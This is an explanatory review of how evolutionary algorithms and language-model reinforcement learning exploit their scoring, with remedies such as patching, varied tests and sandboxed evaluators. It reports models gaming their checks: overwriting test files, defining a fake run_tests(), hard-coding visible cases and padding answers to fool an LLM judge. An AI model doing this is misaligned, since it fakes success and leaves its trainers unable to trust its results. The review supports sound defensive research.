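# Guarding fitness functions against exploitation: evolutionary practice and its use in training language models

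## Fitness functions, rewards and how they are exploited

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search method modelled on breeding. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of the better ones, drops the worse ones and repeats. Engineers and biologists have used such algorithms to produce robot gaits, lenses, electronic circuits, repairs to faulty programs and simulated creatures. In most engineering uses, which candidates reproduce depends on an automatic score, called the fitness function. The program, test suite or simulator that computes the score is called the evaluator.

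Sometimes a candidate uses an exploit, which is a way of scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. The algorithm selects by score alone, so it breeds from that candidate like any other. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, researchers call the use of exploits reward hacking. It matters more now that laboratories train language models by reinforcement learning on work that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming. Some of these models are language model agents, which act over many steps with tools, for example by editing and running code.

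People who evolve programs and robots have dealt with exploits since at least the early 1990s and have developed practices for handling them. How well those practices work for training language models depends partly on how similar the two kinds of training are.

### Selection in an evolutionary algorithm

*Evolutionary Computing*, an overview of the field, describes the general scheme of an evolutionary algorithm. The program fills a population with random candidates and computes the fitness of each. It then selects parents, makes offspring from them, scores the offspring and replaces some parents with some of the offspring, repeating these steps until a stopping rule is met. Offspring differ from their parents through mutation, a random change to one candidate, or recombination, which joins parts of two. Information about the goal enters only through the fitness score, since neither operation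 contains any.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it covers before it falls. The controllers that go farthest become parents, in the hope that some of their offspring will go farther.

Truncation is one simple selection rule. *Pure and Hybrid Evolutionary Computing in Global Optimization of Chemical Structures* (2015) describes it as letting the fittest proportion p of the population reproduce 1/p times each, while the rest leave no copies. If p is one half, every survivor leaves two copies. If one candidate in a population of 1,024 contains an exploit and has the top score, and there is no further mutation, the number of copies of the exploit doubles each generation and fills the population after ten.

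The takeover time here is ten generations. Rudolph defines takeover time as the expected number of iterations until a population with one best individual consists entirely of copies of that individual. Goldberg and Deb introduced the idea in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* and worked it out for several selection rules, including the binary tournament, in which the algorithm repeatedly draws two candidates at random and copies the better one. For a binary tournament in a population of n, they approximate the takeover time as log₂ n + log₂(ln n), or about 13 generations when n is 1,024.

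Under proportionate selection, a candidate's chance of reproducing is its share of the total score, so an exploit spreads faster the more it outscores its rivals. If all the other candidates score the same, each generation multiplies the ratio of exploit copies to other candidates by the ratio of their scores. By Goldberg and Deb's equation, an exploit that scores ten times as much as its rivals takes about six generations to grow from 1 to 1,023 places in a population of 1,024. An exploit that scores one per cent more takes about 1,400. Truncation and tournament selection use only the order of the scores, so an exploit spreads just as fast with a small lead as with a large one.

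### Policy gradients on automatic rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A policy gradient method changes the model's parameters so that outputs with above-average reward become more likely. The reward may come from a deterministic checker such as a unit test, an answer verifier or a theorem prover. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a loop in which the model produces many candidate solutions, the checker scores them, and the next update uses those scores directly.

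Most of the experiments discussed below use a policy gradient method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and the evaluator gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

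Every token of answer i receives the same advantage Aᵢ. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The change is usually limited by a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the original model.

Suppose that one answer in a group of eight is an exploit that earns 1, and the other seven earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33. The exploit's advantage is therefore 0.875/0.33, about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. A correct answer with the same reward as the exploit would get the same advantage. If one of the seven had been correct and also earned 1, both would have had an advantage of about +1.73. The size of the exploit's reward also makes no difference when the others earn 0. Had it earned 100, its advantage would still be about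 +2.65. In that respect GRPO behaves more like truncation selection than like proportionate selection.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the update from a group of answers when each is marked right or wrong. The update points from the failed answers towards the successful ones, and its length is proportional to the standard deviation of the marks. An evenly split group therefore moves the model most, and a group whose answers all get the same mark does not move it at all, whether they are all failures or all successful exploits. Once every answer in every group is a successful exploit, the reward no longer changes the model, and only the KL penalty, if the trainers use one, still pulls it back.

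Dividing by the standard deviation also favours rare successes. When one answer in a group of eight succeeds, GRPO makes an update about two thirds as large as it would for an even split, given the same contrast between good and bad answers. For a variant called Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, the update is less than half as large as for an even split. The division therefore helps a model learn a rare exploit as much as it helps it learn a rare correct solution to a hard problem.

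For an agent, the formula stays the same, but the "answer" is a whole working session. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes sessions in which the model's actions alternate with observations from the environment, such as a program's output, and the update covers only the tokens the model wrote. Since one advantage applies to the whole session, an agent that did forty steps of honest work and then edited the test file would get the same credit for all forty-one steps.

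The two loops differ most in where new candidates come from. An evolutionary algorithm makes them by altering old ones at random. GRPO has no mutation step and samples them from the model, so the model must already write an exploit occasionally before training can strengthen it. If one answer in a hundred is an exploit, a group of eight contains at least one exploit about 8 per cent of the time, and a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, does so about 47 per cent of the time.

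Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tracked this process in 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, using two small models and tests with known loopholes. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers use the loophole. Sampling more answers per prompt could bring onset forward, as the sampling argument predicts. However, the rate of cheating before training was a poor predictor of onset. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach it, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different times. Training on the easy problems first tended to bring onset forward. They suggest that this leaves the hard problems concentrated late in training, where correct answers are too rare to compete with the exploit. The figures for a single group therefore show the direction in which training pushes the model, but they don't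 give a timetable like the ten generations.

Whether a model learns to cheat also depends on its state before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which a model can rewrite both its solution file and the file containing the test. Training rewarded passing the test, and the researchers counted cheating with a second, exact check of the arithmetic that they kept out of training. Only two of eight models learned to cheat under GRPO alone. The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and, before GRPO, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2 per cent of which cheated. Several now learned to exploit the test, and one did so in over 96 per cent of its answers at the final evaluation, although Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout. The cheating examples had entered the data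 unintentionally, because the stronger model sometimes cheated when it failed to find a solution and the filter kept everything that passed the test.

### Four troubles that go under one name

In both loops, selection acts on a measure that stands in for something else. People usually cite Goodhart's law here, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, quotes its popular wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He gives the example of the French colonial government in Hanoi, which paid for rat tails to get rid of rats but led people to farm them.

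Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, state the law formally for language models. They write r* for what the developers want and r̃ for the proxy used in training, and they call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. Reward hacking is then a shift of probability towards outputs that raise r̃ but lower r*. Early in training, the two tend to rise together. Later, strong optimisation pushes the model towards unusual outputs. The evaluator's makers saw few or no outputs of this kind, and the proxy becomes unreliable on them.

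This description fits so many failures that it does little to help fix any one of them. It covers at least four different problems, the last of which is not an exploit.

**A gap in the measure** occurs when the evaluator works as written but the score omits something the designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned it by flipping the block over. Similarly, when Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, they grew tall and fell over. An evolved lens system in Lehman and colleagues' collection met every formal requirement and beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than twenty metres thick.

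**Some exploits rely on a bug in the test environment.** The designer chose a sensible quantity, but the code computes it wrongly or lets the candidate interfere. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and near-perfect ones appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. One of Deng and colleagues' two loopholes gives language models a similar opportunity. The model learns from the prompt that a function called run_tests() will judge its solution but does not see the function, so it can write its own run_tests() that passes anything.

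**Overfitting to fixed cases.** Even with the right measure and a sound evaluator, the test cases may be too few or too regular. Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues wanted neural networks to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison, but the program always presented the two in alternation. Networks evolved that ignored the objects and did the opposite of whatever had last been rewarded. In Deng and colleagues' other loophole, the prompt shows some of the tests. One model's solution to a grid-colouring problem returned the right answers for three particular grid sizes and zero for every other size. Such plain hard-coding was rare at first, much rarer than programs that were merely wrong outside the visible cases, but it still came to dominate training.

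**Deception.** The score can be right about the goal and the way up to it can still lead to a dead end. Lehman makes the point that even a correct objective may have many local optima, solutions that no small change improves. Richard Lenski's team saw what escaping one can take. In Avida, a system of self-copying programs, they looked for the evolution of a function that tests whether two numbers are equal. About half of their populations evolved it. In several of these the line of descent ran through harmful mutations, and two such mutations cut fitness in half. A search that kept only the best candidate at every step would have thrown those ancestors away. (A hard problem on which all eight GRPO answers fail is a different difficulty. There the score is flat and gives no direction, whereas a deceptive score gives a wrong one.)

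Some researchers classify exploits differently. Krakovna and colleagues count simulator bugs as faults in the specification, since the designer wrongly assumed that the simulated physics was sound. They treat reward tampering, in which a system alters the stored reward or objective, as a separate category. Wang and colleagues sort exploits by what the model attacks: surface features such as length, reasoning that is not covered by a final-answer check, the judge, or the surrounding tools and tests.

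Distinguishing the four kinds of problem helps in choosing a repair, because each of the practices used later was designed for only some of them. Shuffling the food and the poison fixed Ellefsen's experiment, but shuffling would not have made the lens thinner. A held-out test, which is not used in selection or training, catches a program that has memorised the visible cases. If both sets of cases share a gap in what they measure, however, the held-out test misses it too. Novelty search, which selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, addresses deception but does not stop a candidate from overwriting a test file.

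### How good the evidence is

Much of what outsiders know about exploits in evolution comes from a 2018 collection by Joel Lehman and colleagues. Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32, which represent the work of more than fifty researchers. The people who submitted these stories became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. The organisers sorted the stories into four groups: misspecified fitness functions, "unintended debugging" of simulators and hardware, legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected, and parallels with biology. Only the first two groups contain exploits, so the often-cited figure of 32 overstates the number of exploits.

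The collection is good evidence that fitness functions are exploited, and it shows how. The same kinds of failure appear in unrelated systems over more than twenty years, from Sims's creatures to an Atari player trained with evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to a model's parameters. In one run, the player's score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million through a bug. The collection also shows that fixing one flaw may not be enough. William Punch used a physicists' energy model to search for stable arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but ended the collaboration when the next result broke another physical law.

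These stories can't be used to estimate how often fitness functions are exploited, because the organisers wanted surprises, contributors sent what they remembered, and nobody collected the runs in which an ordinary fitness function worked. Lehman and colleagues say the most common surprise in the field is probably a divergence between what experimenters intended to select and what they did select. That is a judgement based on experience, and they propose a survey to measure how frequent surprises are. The stories also can't be used to rank the remedies, because each experimenter changed what seemed wrong and stopped when the result looked right, usually without running a comparison.

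Lehman's 2019 chapter explains why better records are scarce. Failed fitness functions often go unpublished because they look like the experimenter's own mistake and tend to fail during the trial and error before the published set-up. The chapter's main purpose was to place such cases within AI safety, using five problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues had listed in 2016: harmful side effects, reward hacking, oversight that is too resource-intensive to apply everywhere, dangerous exploration during learning, and situations that differ from those in training. Lehman finds all five in evolutionary work. Reward hacking was familiar to nearly every practitioner. On the fifth problem, he observes that evolutionary robotics experiments often test a robot only in the situations it was trained in, so overfitting can go unnoticed.

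He also points out that evolutionary experiments mostly run in bare, closed simulations, where a robot has nothing valuable to break. This weakens the comparison with language model agents, which work among files, tools and other programs. Krakovna and colleagues similarly note that a system acting in the real world can affect its own task specification, contrary to a common assumption that holds in a sealed simulator.

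Practitioners who accept all this still disagree about the cause, though many combine remedies. Some blame gaps in the score, and they close the gaps one by one or vary the test conditions so that narrow tricks no longer work. Others blame tests that the search can access or alter, so they hold some tests back and isolate the evaluator so that candidates cannot reach it. Some think the problem is that the tests never change, and they let the tests evolve against the solutions. Others object to using a single number, because a large gain on one measure can hide a failure on another, and they use several objectives or hard limits instead. The most radical view is that it is a mistake to reward only the objective, and those who hold it select for novelty or for a diversity of good solutions.

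## Repairing the score and varying the test conditions

The simplest remedy for exploits that come from gaps in the score is to close the gaps. Practitioners watch what evolved, work out how it earned its score, change the score or the simulator, and run the algorithm again. Lehman describes this as the usual way of dealing with exploits in evolutionary work, and warns that a repair may lead to a different exploit that needs its own repair. Another practice is to vary the test conditions from trial to trial, so that a trick tied to one set of conditions stops earning a high score. People who train language models now do both, often using a second model to monitor the first.

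### Watching, patching and running again

Sims's tall, falling creatures evolved because he scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. A tall body stores energy by standing up, and falling turns that energy into speed. Some creatures somersaulted to keep moving. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle under gravity before the measurement began, so that any toppling happened too early to count towards the score. When Sims later made pairs of creatures compete for a cube, he kept the settling period and also made taller creatures start further back, so that they couldn't win by falling on the cube.

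Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work to breed jumping creatures, had less success. His first score was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes it produced a tall tower that scored well without moving. Krcah then switched to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower would earn almost nothing. Some very tall creatures then evolved whose jumps seemed nearly ten times better. Each had a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot high into the air.

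Sims's repair, a settling period, removed the stored energy that every version of the falling trick needed. Krcah's second score ruled out towers that stood still, but it still rewarded height, because a longer pole lifts its foot further as it turns over. Sims's settling period might not have prevented this either, because the creature started its fall with its own kick.

Krcah's results looked very good until he watched the creatures move. Inspecting solutions directly can reveal problems that don't show up in the score. Marc Schoenauer, for example, used evolution to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, with a standard geological criterion as the fitness function. The layouts scored very well, but an expert who looked at them saw chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data could accept as a solution. Some researchers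 go further and let people choose the parents, a method called interactive evolution. Lehman suggests it as one way to reduce exploits, but people tire of judging long before they have evaluated as many candidates as an algorithm needs.

Simulators need repairs, just as scores do. Sims's simulator at first used the Euler method, which advances the physics in simple steps and builds up errors when things move fast. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Some jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims offers a video with outtakes of such "unexpected methods of cheating". He patched the bugs, and the simulator he published used a more accurate method that estimates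 its error and shortens the time step when needed. After the patches, creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney's team evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with few cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells that sank into the floor between steps, and the force the simulator applied to push them out made them vibrate across the ground. The team increased the damping on contact with the floor, raised the robots' minimum size and changed the rule for the time step. In the video game NERO, evolving robots wiggled up walls they were supposed to walk around. A little-known bug in the game engine made this possible, and the developers found a way to work around the bug.

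Even careful checking may not be enough. Punch was looking for a new low-energy carbon structure like the buckyball, a hollow ball of carbon, and the physicists he worked with supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms. They had presumably vetted it on arrangements that a physicist would consider, but the algorithm piled the carbon atoms onto one point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model allowed it. The physicists' first patch exposed a second flaw, and they then withdrew, so nobody knows how many more patches the model needed.

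### Making an exploit unreliable

A designer can patch an exploit only after someone has found it. Varying the test conditions can also stop exploits that nobody has found, if the designer varies whatever the exploit depends on.

Suppose an honest solution scores 0.7 on every trial, while an exploit scores 1 when some accidental condition of the test holds and 0 when it doesn't. The exploit wins if the condition always holds, but averages only 0.5 if the test is varied so that the condition holds in half the trials. One varied trial is not enough, because the exploit would still score higher half the time. Over ten trials, its average beats 0.7 only about 5 per cent of the time. Varying the conditions therefore requires extra evaluations, and an exploit with a modest failure rate can still win if honest solutions score poorly.

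Ellefsen's networks succeeded by doing the opposite of whatever had last brought a reward, which worked only because food and poison alternated. In a random order with equal numbers of each, that rule would be right only about half the time. The researchers had changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that evolution could not build the answer into the networks, but they had not varied the order. Inspecting the successful networks revealed the trick, because they had almost no connections.

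Designers of programming tasks for language model agents use the same defence. The verifiers in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long software projects, generate inputs for optimisation tasks at the moment of grading. They also check correctness and speed on different inputs, so a function can't store its answers during the first check and return them during the second. Some projects have official test suites that anyone can download, and an agent could simply write the expected outputs into its code. For tasks that involve upgrading software to a new version, the verifiers therefore also use altered copies of the public tests, such as tests for the Ethereum network with changed account balances. (Held-out tests, the subject of the next section, hide cases rather than change them.)

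Choosing which test conditions to vary is harder when the designer doesn't know what a solution depends on. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip, scoring each candidate by how well it distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone when run on the chip. The final circuit occupied a small corner of the chip and had no clock. Some of its cells had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. The circuit depended on physical properties of that particular chip. It did worse when he loaded the same design onto another part of the chip, and it was reliable only within the temperature range of about ten degrees that the chip had experienced during evolution.

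The score in Thompson's experiment was sound, because the circuit did tell the tones apart, but the test conditions were too uniform to produce a circuit worth manufacturing. In later experiments he scored each candidate on several chips held at different temperatures, so a design could do well only if it worked on all of them.

### Adding noise to whatever the simulator gets wrong

Robot controllers that evolve in simulation can come to depend on the simulator's errors and then fail on a real robot, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. Evolving controllers entirely on real robots avoids this problem but takes too long. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment in which evolving collision-free navigation on a Khepera, a small wheeled robot, took 100 generations of 39 minutes each, or 65 hours in total.

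The early advice, as summarised in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, was to base the simulation on measurements from the physical robot, add noise to the sensor readings and the results of motor commands, and calibrate against tests on the real machine. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tried this with a detailed model of the Khepera. They evolved controllers with different amounts of noise in the simulation and then loaded them onto the real Khepera. The robot's behaviour matched the simulation most closely when the amount of noise was realistic.

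By 1997 Jakobi thought that accuracy was the wrong goal for a simulator, because no simulator can include everything or model anything perfectly. A controller needs the simulator to be accurate only in the features it relies on. Jakobi called the features that the designer deliberately models, such as how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby object, the "base set". He called everything else that the program must contain in order to run, such as arbitrary values that fill the gaps, "implementation aspects". A controller will transfer to reality if it relies only on the base set and tolerates the errors in how the simulator models that set.

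The method forces controllers to meet both conditions. The designer picks a base set large enough for the task and varies all the implementation aspects at random from trial to trial, so much that no controller can score reliably by using them. The designer also varies the base set aspects, enough to cover the likely errors but not so much that nothing evolves. Only controllers that do well across many trials count as fit. Jakobi hypothesized that, with simulations built this way, "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete they are".

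Jakobi tested this with very crude simulations based on look-up tables. In one set of experiments, a Khepera robot performed a simple memory task in the real world. In another, a robot whose camera hung from an overhead gantry distinguished a triangle from a square and steered towards the triangle in extremely noisy conditions. In both, the controllers that were reliably fit in simulation behaved very robustly on the real robot. Jakobi counted a transfer as a success if the robot reliably did the task, even if its movements differed from those in the simulation. He later successfully transferred a controller to a walking robot, which was much harder to control because it had sixteen motors to coordinate.

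These results are impressive, but they depend a good deal on the designer's judgement about which features to trust and how far to vary the others. If the designer puts a badly modelled feature in the base set with too little noise, evolution can exploit it as before. A quarter of a century later, Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, agreed that robust controllers require varied conditions, but wrote that the field still lacked methods for choosing suitable ranges of variation.

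Koos, Mouret and Doncieux proposed a way around this in *The Transferability Approach* (2013). They suspected that the best controllers in simulation often succeed by exploiting something the simulator models badly. Their algorithm therefore selects for both performance in simulation and an estimate of how well the behaviour will transfer to the real robot. It occasionally runs a controller on the robot and measures how far its behaviour departs from the simulation. A statistical model uses these measurements to predict the discrepancy for the other controllers. The researchers tried the method on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot that had to walk. In both cases, about ten experiments on the physical robot were enough to find efficient controllers that transferred well.

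The designer no longer has to guess where the simulator is wrong, but must be able to run occasional real-world tests. Lehman compares the way a simulation approximates reality to the way an easily computed fitness score approximates a more accurate one that takes more resources to obtain. Methods for predicting how well results transfer from simulation to reality may therefore also help designers decide when to use the more accurate score.

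### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

Charles Ofria's experiment with digital organisms, or self-copying programs, needed two repairs. He was studying how organisms evolve when mutations are very frequent. They could replicate faster by performing tasks that the system rewarded with faster execution, or they could become more robust to harmful mutations. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to block every mutation that raised the replication rate. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

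Replication rates stayed flat at first, then started to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They appeared not to replicate at all in the test, so the system let them through, and they replicated faster than their parents in the normal environment.

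Ofria first tried to fix this by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the normal environment, so that the organisms could no longer tell the two environments apart. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because the surviving organisms now performed the rewarded tasks at random. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test by not doing it, and then a 50 per cent chance of doing it in the normal environment and replicating faster. One such mutant in four would therefore both pass the test and gain the advantage, and those mutants spread through selection.

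The random inputs made the exploit unreliable, as intended, but the system tested each mutant only once, so a lucky pass could still let it into the population. Had the system tested each mutant ten times and deleted it after any fast result, an organism that did the task half the time would have passed about once in a thousand attempts, but one that did it only one time in twenty would still have passed about 60 per cent of the time.

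Ofria finally solved the problem by no longer using the isolated test as the safeguard. Instead, he tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. He was now measuring replication rate, the quantity he wanted to hold constant, in the environment where it mattered, so a fast organism could no longer hide its speed.

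### Repairs during language model training

The same cycle of exploit and repair appears when language models train against automatic evaluators. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents carry out errands on a simulated phone with email, chat and calendar apps. Its verifier checks every state-changing action against a reference list from human annotators. Some details, such as which email the agent replied to, must match exactly. For free text, a language model judges whether the agent's version is equivalent to the reference.

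When Froger and colleagues used the verifier as a reward in reinforcement learning, an agent found a weakness in the search tasks. The agent's final answer is the only change it makes in these tasks, so the reward depended heavily on how the judge interpreted that one message. The agent learned to fill the message with increasingly complex code. In one example, the user asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events. The agent replied with a long, convoluted series of conditional statements that named nobody, and the judge accepted it. The researchers added a check on the message's style that was the same for every task, and this prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments.

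The verifier agreed with human labels on 98 per cent of 450 hand-labelled sessions, against 72 per cent for a language model that judged everything in one go. But these sessions came from running various models on the benchmark, and a model in training can move towards outputs that no such sample contains. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) documents this with a small model that checked answers to mathematics problems. It did well on fixed tests, but during reinforcement learning its rewards began to diverge from the true quality of the answers after about 450 iterations, and the training eventually collapsed.

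The researchers could see the divergence because at each checkpoint they had a stronger model, GPT-4o, score the answers to 1,000 sampled training questions. Like Koos and colleagues with their real robot, they used a weaker evaluator continuously and a better one occasionally. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which known flaws a model will exploit when it trains against a given judge, so that practitioners can screen judges before training.

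Other researchers let the repairs continue while the model trains. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduced a method called Dynalize for tasks with no checkable answer. There the reward comes from a preference reward model, which is a model trained on human choices between pairs of responses to predict which one people would prefer. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses, together with their scores and whether they did better or worse than the rest of their group. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour and writes a penalty for one of them. A judge then checks every new response against the list of active penalties, and the reward becomes

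r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ Σⱼ hⱼ(x, y)

where r_RM is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, hⱼ is 1 if the response shows habit j and 0 if it does not, and λ is 0.5. When none of the sampled responses triggers a penalty any longer, the system retires it.

The penalty in this formula has to be applied while some responses are still free of the habit, because GRPO-style training compares each response with its group. If a fraction f of the group shows the habit, the penalty lowers the advantage of those responses by λ(1 − f) and raises the advantage of the others by λf. With λ at 0.5 and the habit in 60 per cent of responses, the drop is 0.2 and the rise is 0.3. If every response in the group shows the habit, the penalty cancels out.

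Baldo and colleagues trained a model for 200 steps on two tasks, clinical counselling and short stories, and measured quality with outside benchmarks. When they used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while quality rose and then fell. With Dynalize, quality peaked higher and fell less afterward.

| Task and benchmark | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 |
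|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling (MindEval) | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench Creative Writing) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench Creative Writing) | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The habits were often trivial in a single response. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent, and by the end nearly all the stories contained "galactic", whatever the prompt. Over 90 per cent of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits that Dynalize identified in its own run. The same model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties and judged the main counselling results, so the judging might have been biased towards its own preferences. But when Kimi-K3 judged instead, Dynalize still scored well ahead, at 4.06 against 3.54.

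The researchers also tried the more obvious repair, fixing the reward model itself. They made about 15,000 new training pairs in which the preferred response had none of the listed habits and the rejected one had at least one, and added these to the original 30,000 or so. Then they trained a model from the start against the new reward model. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the habits that appeared were new.

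### Does patching ever end?

A common objection to patching is that it never ends, because every repair sends the search to another gap. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) provide the best support for this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, where they made patching part of the training loop. They wrote 72 simulated settings in which a language model proposes plans under a set of rules, such as an airline's ticket conditions, and earns points for the outcome. For 32 of these, they removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes from real regulations. Whenever the model found a loophole, the system wrote a rule against it and added the rule to the next prompt. Any plan that broke an added rule earned nothing.

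Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered those behind 61 per cent of the historical amendments. In the airline setting it combined several known tricks, such as booking a cheaper flight that connects through the real destination, skipping the last leg and carrying only hand luggage. Making penalties up to twenty times larger delayed the discovery of the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. A KL penalty made little difference either.

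Most runs lasted ten rounds, but Liu and colleagues extended five of them to 100. The model kept finding loopholes throughout, between 12 and 65 in each setting, though many of the later ones were earlier loopholes reworded. A language model wrote the patches, which often banned the visible form of a loophole but left the underlying mechanism intact, and the plans changed to fit the wording. The count of loopholes therefore overstates the number of separate flaws in the rules.

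The long runs also give some support to patching. In four of the five settings, the best score peaked early and then declined, so the remaining loopholes were worth less. In four settings, none of the model's plans passed in the last round. The patches may have closed most of the loopholes worth exploiting, or the dozens of accumulated rules may have become hard for any plan to satisfy. The runs were also an unusually hard test of patching, because the reward favoured plans that beat the previous record and the researchers had chosen rules with known loopholes.

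Patching eventually ended in several of the evolutionary cases. Sims's creatures learned to walk and swim, Cheney's robots stopped vibrating through the floor, and Ofria held his replication rates constant. Two of these repairs removed the source of the exploit. The settling period eliminated the energy that every falling trick needed, and tracking lineages eliminated the gap between tested and actual behaviour. Krcah's second score and many of Liu and colleagues' patches banned one form of an exploit and left its source in place. Liu and colleagues do, however, recommend patches that target mechanisms.

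The kind of evaluator also matters. A physics simulator or a verifier with fixed rules may have only a few flaws worth exploiting. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of human choices learns many small preferences, and optimization can turn any of them into a habit, so it is unsurprising that retraining one on 20 known habits brought out others. Dynalize treats patching such an evaluator as ongoing work. Its list of penalties tended to grow, and the most common habits never quite disappeared.

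The objection is also too strict, because a designer doesn't have to remove every exploit. Selection favours the best-scoring available candidates, so honest solutions only need to score better than the exploits the search can still reach, for as long as it runs. An evaluator that was good enough for one search may therefore fail in a longer run or with a more capable model. In most of the success stories, the experimenters stopped when they liked the results, and nobody then searched ten times harder to check whether the repair held.

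*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. In repeated rounds, one language model attacks an evaluator and another repairs it. Stronger models then attack the result. Attacks succeeded less often as the rounds went on, and repeated repair worked better than collecting many attacks and making one big repair. Some attacks still succeeded at the end, especially when the attacker could read the evaluator's code. A repair can also make the evaluator reject honest work, so each repaired evaluator had to accept known good solutions and leave the task solvable for a fresh model.

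Varying the conditions reduces the number of patches that designers need, because it weakens exploits before anyone has identified them. However, there is evidence that varied training can also favour reward seeking, a general tendency to work out what the grader rewards. Patching always comes after an exploit has appeared. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can penalise a habit only once it shows up in the model's responses. Lehman points out that an exploit's first appearance in a closed simulation wastes little beyond the experimenter's time. An agent with access to real files and tools may do harm the first time. Zeng and colleagues made their first change before any attack, moving the evaluator into a separate sandbox that the agent could not modify. That step alone defeated most attacks based on publicly documented exploits.

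## Judging programs by tests they have not seen and cannot touch

Moving the evaluator into a separate sandbox stops the agent from interfering with the score but doesn't make the score a better measure. Researchers who evolve repairs for faulty programs found years ago that they needed such barriers and also had to judge repairs by tests not used to produce them. Their field, automated program repair, is the closest evolutionary precedent for coding agents because in both, a test suite decides whether a code change counts as a success.

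### GenProg and its exploits

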